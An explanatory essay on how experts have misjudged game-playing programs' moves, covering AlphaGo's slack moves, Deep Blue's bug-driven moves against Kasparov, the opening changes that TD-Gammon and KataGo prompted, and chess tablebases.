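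Fan checked the data and found that AlphaGo "was not confused the way it had been in game 4" and that the win rate had barely changed. He still called the choice foolish from the human perspective of seeking the best move, but thought White was by no means behind on the whole board.

The dead stones turned out to be useful. With move 60, AlphaGo began a sequence elsewhere that Black could have refuted earlier in the game. The refutation no longer worked because it would have let White revive the dead stones. By move 68, White had made a large gain and shut Black into the corner, and AlphaGo put its chance of winning above 70%. Fan adds that AlphaGo may still have missed a chance to secure the win.

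Lee then made what Fan considers a tremendous blunder at move 79, when he turned back to make his invading stones safe instead of extending into the centre. Fan thinks Lee would have extended in perhaps nine games out of ten. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning rose to 76% at move 80, 84% at move 90 and 92% at move 144. Lee resigned after 280 moves.

### What "mistake" means for those stones

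The steady win rate is weaker evidence for AlphaGo's choice than it seems. AlphaGo's value network had also given a favourable estimate at move 79 of game four, just as the program was going wrong. Judging a move by how far the program's own estimate drops is also a problem because the estimate before the move reflects only the continuations that the search has found promising. If AlphaGo had overlooked the connection that saved its stones, its estimate never included the benefit of playing it, so the graph would not drop when AlphaGo missed it. A flat win rate shows that the game went about as AlphaGo expected, but not whether AlphaGo had missed something better.

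Redmond suspected that AlphaGo had simply missed the "tombstone squeeze", a capturing technique that human players learn as a pattern but that takes a long sequence of moves to work out from scratch. It also isn't plausible that AlphaGo gave up the stones because it was already winning easily. Its estimated chance of winning was 56% at move 26 and only reached the seventies around move 68, so it still had a lot to gain from a move that would decide the game.

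The rest of the game is evidence for AlphaGo's assessment. Its estimate never collapsed as it had in game four, and it won. But some of that success came from Lee's retreat at move 79, and the commentators didn't agree that White was ahead. David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, thought AlphaGo had only drawn level by move 90, when its own estimate was already 84%.

The commentators were probably right that AlphaGo had a better move than 58, and Fan, who had seen the data, agreed with them. That makes it a mistake by estimate. It was a mistake in theory only if it turned a winning position for White into a losing one, and the evidence for that is poor. It is even harder to say whether it was a mistake in practice. Fan suspects Lee backed down at move 79 because his unexpected gains had made him feel he was ahead. If so, losing the stones may have helped AlphaGo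 win, though nothing suggests the program chose the move for that reason.

### Slack moves

Late in game two, AlphaGo's move 167 seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators said it looked like a blatant mistake. AlphaGo still won, and An Younggil suggested afterwards that a slack-looking move by AlphaGo might be better regarded as a declaration of victory.

A move is slack if it gives up points that the player could have kept. Because AlphaGo ignored the margin of victory, it would give up points for even a small gain in safety. In a hypothetical game where it led by 10 points, it would give up 6 of them to rule out a risky invasion rather than defend all its territory and allow the invasion.

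| AlphaGo's move | If all goes well | Chance of winning | If the game goes wrong | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend everything | Wins by 10 | 96% | Loses by 20 | +8.8 |
| Give up 6 points | Wins by 4 | 99% | Loses by 20 | +3.8 |

AlphaGo gives up points when doing so makes a win more likely. For example, it will play a move that shrinks its lead from 10 points to 4 if the move raises its chance of winning from 96% to 99%. A commentator who counts territory sees the lost points and concludes that AlphaGo has blundered. *Learning to Play* notes a choice of this kind in AlphaGo's earlier match against Fan Hui, where the program passed over another point to play a safer move at move 135 of the second game.

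Slack moves don't always make a win safer. If two moves both win 99.9% of the time, one by 10 points and the other by 1, a program that chooses moves only by win rate may play the second and give up nine points without improving its chances. This is harmless only if the 99.9% is accurate, and a larger lead would have protected the program against errors in its own evaluation.

By the fifth game, experts could use slack play as a clue to how AlphaGo rated its chances. When AlphaGo left its central territory undefended and played a solid jump at move 100, Fan took this as a sign that the program was very optimistic about the result. Six moves later, its estimated chance of winning was 86%. Slack play could reveal only AlphaGo's own estimate, however, and that estimate had been too optimistic in game four.

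### How a score estimate changed this

KataGo also considers points when it chooses a move, and even a small weight on points gives it a reason to avoid giving up points needlessly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each point of average margin counts the same as 0.2 percentage points of win rate. In the table above, giving up 6 points still scores higher, by 99.8 to 97.8, because the extra safety is worth more than the territory. But between two moves that both win 99.9% of the time, KataGo picks the one with the larger average margin.

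When a program is behind, adjusting komi can also keep it from making hopeless threats. Kierulf's remedy was to adjust komi internally until the program had a good chance of winning, so that it would play sensible moves and stay close enough to profit from a later error. His program SmartGo does this. He doubted that it would work well for AlphaGo, whose value network had learned to estimate which side was winning but not by how many points.

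Taking points into account didn't prevent KataGo from becoming strong either. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, reports that the program compared very favourably with ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, two open programs modelled on AlphaZero. KataGo differed from them in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its score estimate.

For people reviewing games, KataGo's score estimate may matter more than the change in playing style. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022), which used KataGo to annotate professional games, explains that ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero evaluate only the win rate, which swings dramatically when the score is close. Near the end of a game, a player who leads by half a point can turn an almost certain win into an almost certain loss with a one-point mistake, while a player who is 30 points ahead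 can waste 10 points and hardly change the win rate. KataGo shows the points lost in both cases and estimates who will own each part of the board. Morse told Lantz that this made KataGo immediately more useful for teaching than any earlier program.

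## Deep Blue's unexplained moves against Kasparov in 1997

In May 1997, Garry Kasparov resigned the second game of his match against Deep Blue in a position that analysts soon judged to be a draw. He didn't believe the computer could have allowed him one. According to a popular story, a meaningless move at the end of the first game had already convinced him that it calculated further ahead than he did. Commentators gave AlphaGo a similar benefit of the doubt in game four, hesitating to condemn its bad moves because its strange moves had worked before.

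Kasparov won the first of the six games, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last. He had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, so he led 6½–5½ over the two matches. The results did not show that the machine could reliably beat him. IBM had kept the new version's games secret, so he had to judge its strength from the moves it played against him.

Chess players name squares by column (a to h) and row (1 to 8). "44...Rd1" means that Black's 44th move put a rook on d1, and the dots mark it as Black's move.

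### The rook move at the end of game one

Deep Blue played Black in the first game. By move 44 it had two rooks against a rook and a bishop, but Kasparov had two pawns side by side, each two squares from becoming a queen. Deep Blue moved a rook to d1 and resigned after Kasparov pushed a pawn.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, explained the move to the statistician Nate Silver for Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. Campbell repeated the story in a radio feature by Foo (2014), *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. He said Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but at the last second a bug made it play a completely different move, which he called random.

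Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's chief designer, gives more detail in his book *Behind Deep Blue*, quoted in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* (Hyatt). According to Hsu, the intended move was 44...Rf5+, a check that would have prolonged the game. The same bug had made a smaller version of the machine throw away a pawn in a training match against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. It involved the program's time management, and Hsu's colleague Joe Hoane fixed it that night.

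The two engineers therefore agree that Deep Blue had a sensible move ready and a bug replaced it. Neither account supports the common retelling, in which the program failed to select a move and fell back on a fail-safe that picked one at random. Klint Finley, writing for Wired in 2012, confused two games when he attributed to the bug a move that the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan had called "incredibly refined". That description fits Deep Blue's play in game two, after Hoane's repair.

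The grandmaster John Nunn analysed the ending in 1997, in notes republished in Friedel's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (2014). In his main line after 44...Rf5+, White still gets a new queen, but not until move 53. If Black was already lost, 44...Rd1 was a mistake only in practice, because it ended the game while Kasparov still had several chances to go wrong.

Kasparov mistook Deep Blue's blunder for a brilliant move. According to Boyd's (2015) summary of Nate Silver's argument, he concluded that "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence". He reasoned that the program would choose a move that lost at once only if it had seen, many moves ahead, that every alternative lost too.

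The evidence that the move affected Kasparov's later play is weak. Campbell told Foo he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move, but he said the effect on Kasparov's play was only his own theory and he didn't know whether it was true. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard asked Kasparov about the idea and reported that he called it ridiculous. Frederic Friedel, who was on Kasparov's team in New York, might have been able to settle the question, but in 2014 he told readers to judge for themselves.

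Kasparov's behaviour after the game doesn't suggest alarm either. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report written soon after the match, the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) describe him as exuberant when he came down to take questions from the audience. They thought the machine's play had exactly matched his expectations. In his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, which a forum user quotes at length (Leto, in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*), Kasparov recalls wondering during game two how "the time-wasting computer from game one" could play so well. That is hard to reconcile with his having been in awe of it since the night before. He does have a motive to deny that a software bug fooled him, but a team could puzzle over a move without its champion losing confidence.

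There is better evidence that the chess programmer Bob Hyatt read depth into the move. When Nate Silver's book came out, Hyatt doubted the story that the move was random. According to another user in the thread, he suggested that 44...Rd1 might have been the best move Deep Blue saw, which would imply a very deep search. Hyatt had proofread Hsu's manuscript years earlier but forgotten the passage about the bug, and he changed his mind when a user quoted it. Kasparov's team could easily have made the same error overnight, since an expert on chess programs made it 15 years later with nothing at stake.

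### The moves that seemed too human

Deep Blue had White in game two and gradually forced Kasparov into a passive position. At move 36, it could have moved its queen to b6 and then won two pawns. According to The Independent's chess column, grandmasters in the audience predicted this. Kasparov expected it too, because he thought computers took material whenever they could. In exchange for the pawns, Black would have pushed a pawn to e4 and brought his queen into play behind it.

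Deep Blue instead exchanged pawns with 36.axb5 and then played 37.Be4, putting its bishop on the square that Black's pawn needed and leaving Black with no active plan. Nunn called 36.axb5 remarkable, since most computers took the material at once, and wondered whether "very deep analysis" or subtle programming lay behind it. After game three, Kasparov said that only the world's top players could have found 37.Be4, and suggested that people might have been choosing moves for the machine. Even a week after the match, he wrote that Deep Blue had shown "a very human sense of danger".

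IBM's engineers would have struggled to answer Kasparov on the spot. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, a Scientific American interview about the 1996 match, Campbell said it was hard to explain what the machine did because it searched something like 20 billion moves. Hsu added that the team could see only one line of play from that search.

IBM later published Deep Blue's logs, and Hyatt posted the part for move 37. After 33 seconds, Deep Blue still ranked the queen move first, scoring it as an advantage of 0.55 pawns. When it searched one ply (one player's move) deeper, the queen move's score dropped to 0.32, and the bishop move, which had seemed to show a human sense of danger, scored 0.37. Deep Blue stopped after 199 seconds and played the bishop move. Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that it took roughly 15 minutes, which doesn't match the log.

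The logs came from IBM, so they were unlikely to convince anyone who suspected the company. Reproducing the moves on other people's programs is better evidence. Hyatt's engine, Crafty, also ranked the queen move first initially, then switched to 37.Be4 within 30 seconds on old hardware. By 2017, the engine on Kasparov's laptop chose 37.Be4 in less than ten seconds but rated the queen move nearly as good.

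The quieter 36.axb5 took longer to confirm. In *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, Mader (2006) ran one leading engine for a day and another for two days, and neither chose the move. In another forum thread, *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch*, a user wrote that all the strong programs of the time ranked it first or second. Even if engines had failed to reproduce the move, that would have been poor evidence of cheating. Hsu told Scientific American that Deep Blue itself might behave differently if it faced the same position twice, because its processors searched in parallel.

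Both of the moves that experts admired were sound, but the experts misjudged what it took to find them. Kasparov accepted this in *Deep Thinking* and wrote that he owed the Deep Blue team an apology.

### The resignation

Kasparov recalls that after 37.Be4 he could barely make his next few moves. At move 43 he checked with his queen, "almost out of spite". Deep Blue moved its king to f1, towards the centre, instead of into the corner. It then attacked his queen with a rook, 45.Ra6, and he resigned. Material was still level, with a queen, a rook, a bishop and six pawns on each side.

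Kasparov could have drawn the game with 45...Qe3, which gives up the bishop but exposes the white king to perpetual check, a series of checks it cannot escape. People following the match online found the move overnight with the help of engines, and Kasparov's team told him around lunch the next day.

Kasparov had considered invading with his queen but dismissed the idea. He reasoned that computers are especially good at seeing long sequences of checks, and Deep Blue had passed up simple ways to make its king safe. He therefore assumed it had calculated that the checks were harmless, and found it "inconceivable" that it would let him chase the king to a draw.

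Deep Blue had not calculated that 45...Qe3 would draw. *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014), which compares Deep Blue's logs with a later engine, shows that Deep Blue put its advantage at 1.62 pawns and expected Kasparov to exchange queens. The Independent's columnist considered the same exchange and declared Black "totally helpless". Two days later, according to The Independent, the IBM team leader C.J. Tan announced on stage during game three that his team had given Deep Blue the move 45...Qe3. After several minutes, it evaluated the position as a draw.

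Komodo 8, running on a home computer, took four seconds to cut its estimate of White's advantage from about two pawns to 0.40 and give a main line that ended in repeated checks. A few people still disagree that the position is a draw. A user in the thread *Deep Blue Game 2* quotes, but doubts, an analysis in which White keeps the better position by retreating the queen to c6. Another player checked that line using analysis from several sources and reported, in the thread with Leto's extracts, that it also leads to a draw. The position has 20 pieces, far too many for a tablebase, so "draw" here means that years of engine-assisted analysis have not produced a convincing win.

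Analysts disagree about where Deep Blue went wrong. Nunn blamed the king move and gave 44.Kh1 as winning. An engine check in *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches* supports his view, showing White's advantage falling from 2.20 to 0.63 at that point. Albert Silver blames the rook move and says 45.Ra1 was correct. Both moves may have reduced White's estimated advantage, but they could both have turned a theoretical win into a draw only if Kasparov's move in between had given the win back.

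### How a reputation hides errors

Kasparov missed a real error because he had already decided how strong his opponent was. Greengard told Foo that a player facing a human in that position would suspect a miscalculation and try the checks, but "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt". Kasparov likewise wrote that he would never have given up so easily against a person.

This kind of deference can reinforce itself. Suppose a player thinks there is a 50% chance that a program calculates much further ahead than he does, and it then plays a move he can't explain. If a far-sighted program plays such moves 10% of the time for good reasons, and an ordinary one plays them 10% of the time by mistake, the move is no evidence either way. But if he assumes that an ordinary program would make such a mistake only 1% of the time, he becomes 91% sure that this one is far-sighted, and a second such move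 makes him 99% sure. Two bugs would be enough to convince him that an ordinary program was far-sighted, and he would then assume that a move caused by a third bug had a good reason behind it.

37.Be4 was a strong move, but Kasparov wrongly assumed that a program able to find it could not also overlook a draw. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that the consequences of the bishop move were within the range of Deep Blue's search, while the perpetual check was slightly beyond it. To a human grandmaster, finding the bishop move seems much harder than seeing the draw, so it looked impossible that the same player could find the move and miss the draw. When Kasparov learned of the draw, he at first suspected that people had played some of the machine's moves, instead of concluding that its play was uneven. Shin Jinseo had to make a similar judgement in 2026 about an odd opening move by KataGo.

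Kasparov could have tested Deep Blue's move by playing 45...Qe3 and seeing how it replied. He was about to resign, so he had nothing to lose on the board. He therefore had less reason to defer to Deep Blue than a player who has no way to test a stronger opponent's move, for whom deferring is often sensible. A draw would have given him half a point, and with the other results unchanged the match would have ended 3–3 instead of 3½–2½ to Deep Blue. Resigning may also have hurt him in the later games, because he says the shame made it nearly impossible for him to play afterwards.

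The claim that deference caused the resignation rests mainly on Kasparov's own word, and his fullest account appeared 20 years later. His statements from 1997 support part of it. He said after game three that Deep Blue's play had stunned him, and wrote a week after the match that game two had "left a scar in my memory". But he also gives other reasons for resigning. He hated passive positions, wanted to leave with some dignity and hoped to save energy for the next game. Any of these could have led him to stop looking for a defence even if his opponent had been human. The draw was also hard to see, so he might have missed it even if he had searched. But he would only have needed to try the queen move and keep finding checks, not to see the whole draw in advance.

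## Opening moves that backgammon and Go experts rejected and later adopted

Leading backgammon and Go players shared opinions about the opening for decades, then changed their minds because of computer programs. They had years to test the new moves, whereas Kasparov misjudged Deep Blue alone and within minutes, so their reversals are better evidence of how a whole profession finds out that it was wrong.

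### How TD-Gammon learned

In backgammon, each player moves 15 checkers around a track of 24 points according to the roll of two dice, and the first to take them all off the board wins. A player can hit a lone opposing checker by landing on it, which sends it back to the start, but cannot land on a point where the opponent has two or more checkers. Winning before the loser has taken off any checkers is a gammon and counts double. A position's equity is the average score a player can expect from it.

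Gerald Tesauro of IBM built the program TD-Gammon around a neural network that estimates the chances of a normal win or a gammon for each side. The program scores every legal move this way and plays the one with the highest expected result. As Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains, it learned by playing against itself, starting from random play. After every move, it adjusted the network's weights to bring its previous estimate closer to its new one:

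change in weights = α × (new estimate − old estimate) × Σ λ^k × g_k

Here g_k is the change in the weights that would raise the estimate for the position k moves earlier, α sets the size of the step, and λ sets how much the correction affects earlier positions. If λ is 0.7, for example, the position three moves earlier gets about a third as much correction as the latest one. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the new estimate.

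Early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between humans. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the locations of the checkers played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. The stronger versions also received features based on expert concepts, but they learned from results how much each feature was worth.

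### Slotting and splitting

Backgammon players number the points from 24 down to 1 in the direction they move. Each player starts with two checkers on 24 and five on 6. According to Tesauro, experts had for 30 years almost always played the 1 in an opening 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a checker from 6 to 5, which is called slotting. Slotting prepares to occupy a very valuable point, but after an opening 2-1 the opponent can hit the lone checker with 15 of the 36 possible rolls. TD-Gammon's evaluations favored splitting, which means moving one checker from 24 to 23.

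In 1992 Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published an article on TD-Gammon that included a rollout in which splitting did better than slotting. A few top players tried splitting and had some notable tournament successes, and others then adopted it. By 1995, Tesauro writes, slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

TD-Gammon was not yet superhuman when the backgammon experts changed their opening because of it. Robertie estimated that its first version would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points a game against world-class players. Kasparov, by contrast, deferred to Deep Blue because he thought it calculated further ahead than he did.

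Tesauro may also have overstated how much experts had agreed. In *Backgammon Openings*, Keith (2006) says that players have argued for centuries over how to play 2-1, and quotes a 1975 book that found "hidden power" in splitting with 4-1. In his sample of online games from 1994 to 2004, mostly between advanced players and experts, players still slotted 36% of the time with 2-1 and 20% of the time with 4-1.

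### What a rollout can settle

A computer compares two plays by playing out each resulting position thousands of times with different dice. Keith gives these GNU Backgammon results for an opening roll of 4-1. Both plays use the 4 to move a checker from the 13 point to the 9 point. A backgammon is a rare win that counts triple.

| Result | Split | Slot |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 49.84% | 50.00% |
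| Of all games, gammons or better won | 14.05% | 14.14% |
| Of all games, backgammons won | 0.58% | 0.62% |
| Games lost | 50.16% | 50.00% |
| Of all games, gammons or worse lost | 13.48% | 14.48% |
| Of all games, backgammons lost | 0.59% | 0.91% |
| Equity in points | +0.0024 | −0.0063 |

Equity is the sum of the three winning percentages minus the sum of the three losing percentages, all divided by 100. Slotting wins slightly more games but loses one more gammon in every hundred games. Overall, splitting is better by 0.0087 points a game.

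The dice affect the result of a single game far more than a difference that small. With the frequencies in the table, the result typically varies by about 1.4 points, so a player going by results alone would need roughly 200,000 games with each play to distinguish a difference of 0.0087 points from luck. The tournament successes that helped splitting spread were therefore almost worthless as evidence.

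Luck also obscured the results of matches between humans and TD-Gammon. Robertie beat version 2.1 by one point over 40 games, but luck alone typically shifts the result of such a session by about nine points, even without the doubling cube, which lets players raise the stakes.

Modern rollouts reduce the noise by subtracting the program's estimate of how lucky each roll was. eXtreme Gammon's *Opening at 5 away* gives a 2012 rollout of 62,208 games for an opening 5-1 at one match score. Splitting led by only 0.0032, but the rollout still gave 98% confidence that it was better.

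That confidence accounts for luck with the dice, but not for mistakes in the program's play, which rolling out more games doesn't remove. Tesauro reports that experts had found rollouts reliable for most normal positions, even with a program of intermediate strength. He also explains that a program can rank moves well when its estimates are off by a tenth of a point or more, because the positions it compares are so similar that it misjudges them by about the same amount and the errors cancel. But the errors have to cancel almost completely for a ranking based on a difference of 0.0087 to be reliable.

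In Keith's 2006 rollout, slotting with 2-1 was ahead again by 0.0043, and he writes that most experts now favoured it. eXtreme Gammon's *Opening at 4 away* also puts slotting first with 2-1 at one match score, by 0.0087, but at another score splitting is better by 0.0341 in eXtreme Gammon's analysis. The experts before 1992 may well have been right about 2-1 in ordinary games, and experts may then have abandoned a good play for a slightly worse one. Keith notes that even with 4-1 the gap had been shrinking as programs improved, and that slotting might one day come out ahead.

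TD-Gammon's verdict on a play from the 1988 World Cup final rests on a much larger difference. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled double 4, which gave him four moves of 4. He used two to hit a checker and occupy a point, and the other two to form a block by moving two checkers from 11 to 7. Three world-class commentators, including Robertie, approved. TD-Gammon chose the same first two moves but would have used the others to advance two checkers from 21 to 17. Experts considered 21 the better defensive position, so Tesauro found it hard to imagine a good human choosing this play.

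TD-Gammon's rollout favored its own choice by nearly a tenth of a point, more than ten times the difference between splitting and slotting with 4-1. If results vary about as much as they do from the opening, around 1,500 games with each play would be enough to detect this advantage. Sylvester's play was probably an unnoticed error, although TD-Gammon both proposed the alternative and evaluated the two plays.

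### The early 3-3 invasion

In Go, the 3-3 point is where the two third lines meet near a corner. If a player has a stone on the neighbouring 4-4 point, the opponent can invade at 3-3 and make a small, safe territory in the corner. In return, the first player gets a wall of stones facing outward. Teachers used to call this invasion a beginner's error in the opening, because the corner was worth only about ten points and they thought a wall on a nearly empty board was worth more. Professionals usually waited until other stones nearby had reduced the wall's value.

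Around New Year 2017, Master, an improved version of AlphaGo, won all 60 of its fast online games against professionals, including the world's best. It invaded at 3-3 in the opening of several games, and professionals soon began to do the same.

The programs rated the wall lower than humans did. In the older sequences, the invader often finished with an exchange on the second line that led the opponent to repair weak points in the wall. Programs tend to skip that exchange and play elsewhere, so the weak points remain.

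Fan's *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* describes a similar trade in a game AlphaGo played against itself, though it did not begin with a 3-3 invasion. In one variation, White lives in the corner and Black gets a wall facing the left side. Because that side is still open, White has room to approach and stop Black from using the wall to build territory there. Professionals had valued the wall because the board was open, but the open space also gave the opponent room to neutralise the wall.

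Later in the same game, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang called the position totally one-sided in White's favour. White had great potential in the centre, but AlphaGo put White's chance of winning at just 51.5%. Fan pointed out that Black had plenty of territory and that it was unclear how much of the centre White would get. White won, but only after AlphaGo's estimate had swung to 56% for Black. If professionals generally overvalued influence, that would explain why they had rejected the early invasion, but one game is not enough evidence that they did.

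Master's 60 wins are weak evidence that the invasion is sound. Morse told Lantz that another program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals even when it gives them a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. A program that strong could lose a few points in every opening and still win 60 games in a row.

KataGo also plays early 3-3 invasions, which is better evidence for the move because KataGo learned without human games. But it too learned by self-play, and Tesauro warned that in games without dice, self-play can produce "some horrible strategy" that works only against itself. Dice force a backgammon program to deal with varied positions, while a Go program needs another source of variety. Professionals have since faced the invasion in many serious games without finding a refutation, so it is unlikely to be a blunder, though they could easily have missed a loss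 of half a point.

### Whether professionals improved

The invasion was part of a wider change in professional play. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate the win rate after both. They then calculated a quality score:

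quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the human's gives 49%, the human's move scores 97. The average score changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

The researchers also recorded the first move in each game that produced a sequence new to their data. These novel moves started to come earlier in the game, and they got better. After allowing for the player and the stage of the game, novel moves scored 0.61 percentage points below other moves before the programs appeared and 0.09 points below them afterwards. Novel moves improved by 1.11 points, compared with 0.60 for other moves.

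This evidence is partly circular because professionals studied with KataGo and similar programs, and KataGo then graded their moves. If KataGo overrated the 3-3 invasion, players who adopted the invasion would get higher scores for copying its error. KataGo is so much stronger than any human that most of the measured improvement is probably real, but the score cannot show whether any particular new opening is better than the one it replaced. A fairer test would compare the results of equally strong humans who play the old and new openings, though detecting small differences would again require many games.

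Experts may also have rejected good openings before there was a program to correct them. Quality over the first ten moves seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen. Shin and colleagues suggest, only as a possibility, that professionals found better openings and gave them up because they did not fully appreciate them. This suggestion also depends on KataGo's grading.

Improving the opening may have little effect on who wins. An average gain of 0.6 percentage points in win rate per move would add up to about 18 points over a player's first 30 moves, if the gains accumulated. But KataGo's win rates are based on play at its own level for the rest of the game, and humans make larger mistakes later. Wu, KataGo's developer, argues that small opening advantages matter between top programs but much less between humans. He thinks players have probably gained more from having their mistakes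 corrected quickly and consistently than from any big strategic change.

Morse goes further, saying that top players generally no longer apply most of what they learned from AI when they play one another. He said this in 2026, five years after the study's professional data end, so the study can't be used to test his claim. He also thinks that players who understand the programs' opening principles can still outplay those who don't, so he can't mean that the lessons became useless.

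### Understanding and imitation

Memorised moves cannot account for all of the improvement. When Shin and colleagues left out the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves had also improved. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had already left every recorded sequence by move 21. Players also responded better to moves that departed from KataGo's preferred line. To check whether players had copied novel moves from programs, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record at the point just before AlphaGo's victory. Human moves that repeated those sequences then no longer counted as novel, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

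Professionals had therefore learned something they could use in unfamiliar positions. They may have understood why the programs' moves worked, or they may only have picked up a general preference, such as valuing walls less, without knowing when it fails.

Backgammon offers a clearer test of understanding. Keith's explanation for splitting with 4-1 is that slotting loses more gammons. If so, slotting should be better when a gammon counts the same as an ordinary loss, for example when both players need one point to win the match. The rollout supports this, since slotting wins slightly more games. A player who has only memorised "split with 4-1" will make the wrong play at that score.

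Morse tests his ideas about Go in a similar way. He predicts that changing a sequence will gain half a point, then checks with KataGo. If KataGo shows a three-point loss instead, he tries to work out what he missed. He says professionals now study openings more for principles than for exact sequences, though they still have to memorise a few complicated ones.

Weaker players seem to imitate more. Morse says they treat the program as an answer sheet and have become far too confident about which move is right. An average amateur in the same online discussion as Wu cited a common sequence that begins with a 3-3 invasion. He wrote that the alternatives had practically disappeared at his level because players had been told those alternatives were bad and lacked the skill to see why.

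## Positions that have been solved exactly, and how experts do on them

Shin and colleagues used KataGo to grade professional Go moves, but they had no way to grade KataGo itself. Chess tablebases give the exact result for positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, so anyone can use them to check whether a grandmaster's or an engine's move in those positions is right.

### Working backwards from checkmate

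To build a tablebase, a computer lists every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. It marks the checkmates as lost for the player to move, then repeatedly works out the results of other positions from those already marked. A position is won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. When no new marks appear, the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the computer solves those first.

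For example, suppose White has a king on g6 and a rook on a8, Black has only a king on g8, and it is Black's move. Black is checkmated. If the rook is on a1 instead and it is White's move, White wins in one move by playing the rook to a8. One step further back, the rook is still on a1, but the black king is on h8 and it is Black's move. The white king guards g7 and h7, so Black must move to g8 and loses to the same rook move. By counting these steps, the computer also works out how long each win takes.

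A tablebase doesn't depend on anyone's skill at chess, but the software that builds it could have a bug. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) write in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that the only known way to validate a tablebase was to build another from scratch and compare the two. They set out to do this for two bishops against a queen, an ending with about 100 million positions.

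In chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Tablebases that ignore this rule count some positions as wins even though the defender could claim a draw first.

### Slow wins that experts took for draws

Two bishops can force checkmate against a lone king, so a defender who also has a knight must avoid losing it. The 19th-century analysts Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz recommended putting the knight on b7 with the king beside it. For more than a century, players believed this defence held, though they knew the bishops could win if the defender didn't reach it. In a 1961 world championship game, Mikhail Botvinnik resigned seven moves after entering this ending against Mikhail Tal.

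In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, computed the whole ending of two bishops against a knight. The bishops win from all but a few trivial positions, although it can take 66 moves, so defending with the knight on b7 only delays defeat. Textbooks had considered that defence a draw, and players who agreed to a draw against it gave up a theoretical win. But the advice to defend this way was good in practice, because a win that needs 66 moves runs into the 50-move limit.

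Analysts had also thought that a queen could only draw against two bishops, and that a queen and bishop could only draw against two rooks. Computers found that the queen's side usually wins both endings, but the first can take 71 moves and the second more than 80. Howard Staunton, however, correctly concluded in 1847 that two bishops and a knight normally beat a rook, while a bishop and two knights normally don't. These famous examples can't show how often experts were wrong, but in all three errors they mistook a very slow win for a draw.

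### Queen against rook

Experts were right that a queen normally beats a rook, but many couldn't carry out the win. In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne played the side with the queen against Belle, a chess machine that defended by looking up its moves in a tablebase. Browne could have won in 31 moves. After 45, he realised he wouldn't win within the 50-move limit. He studied the ending, tried a different starting position later that month, and captured the rook on the 50th move.

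Humans could also hold the defence. Peter Svidler had the queen against Boris Gelfand in 2001, in a position he could have won in 13 moves, but the game was drawn under the 50-move rule. The same position with the colours reversed arose between Alexander Morozevich and Dmitry Jakovenko in 2006, and that game was also drawn.

If the 50-move rule is ignored, the player with the queen can play such a game without making a theoretical mistake, because they can keep a won position for 50 moves without getting any closer to winning. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the distance to the win is shrinking, as well as whether each move preserves the win.

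### Why perfect moves can look aimless

A position that Philidor published in 1777 shows how a winning move can seem to achieve nothing. White has a king on c6 and a queen on a5, and Black has a king on b8 and a rook on b7. If it is Black's move, he soon loses the rook or is checkmated. For example, if the rook goes to b1, the queen gives a series of checks that ends on h7, where it attacks both the king and the rook. If it is White's move, he wants the same position with Black to move. The queen checks on e5 and a1 and then returns to a5, while the black king steps into the corner and back, so every piece is where it started but Black has to move.

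A specialist can explain this manoeuvre because it has a single purpose. A tablebase gives only results and distances, without explanations. If one move wins in 40 and another in 41, the tablebase ranks the first higher, even if the second follows a plan that a human could understand and remember. The defender's best move is the one that lasts longest against perfect play, and that move may not resemble any defence that players have learned.

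To find out whether study helps, Michie's group tested John Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost endgame scholar, after he had studied two bishops against a knight. They concluded that he had achieved "at least partial mastery" but could not master the whole ending. Browne's second game also suggests that study helps, though its starting position may have been easier than the first game's.

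Michie and Hayes-Michie then sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest wins in the ending with two bishops against a queen, and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be made public. The report attributes the poor response to awe at the problem's complexity, but the other grandmasters may just have been busy.

### How often people make provable mistakes

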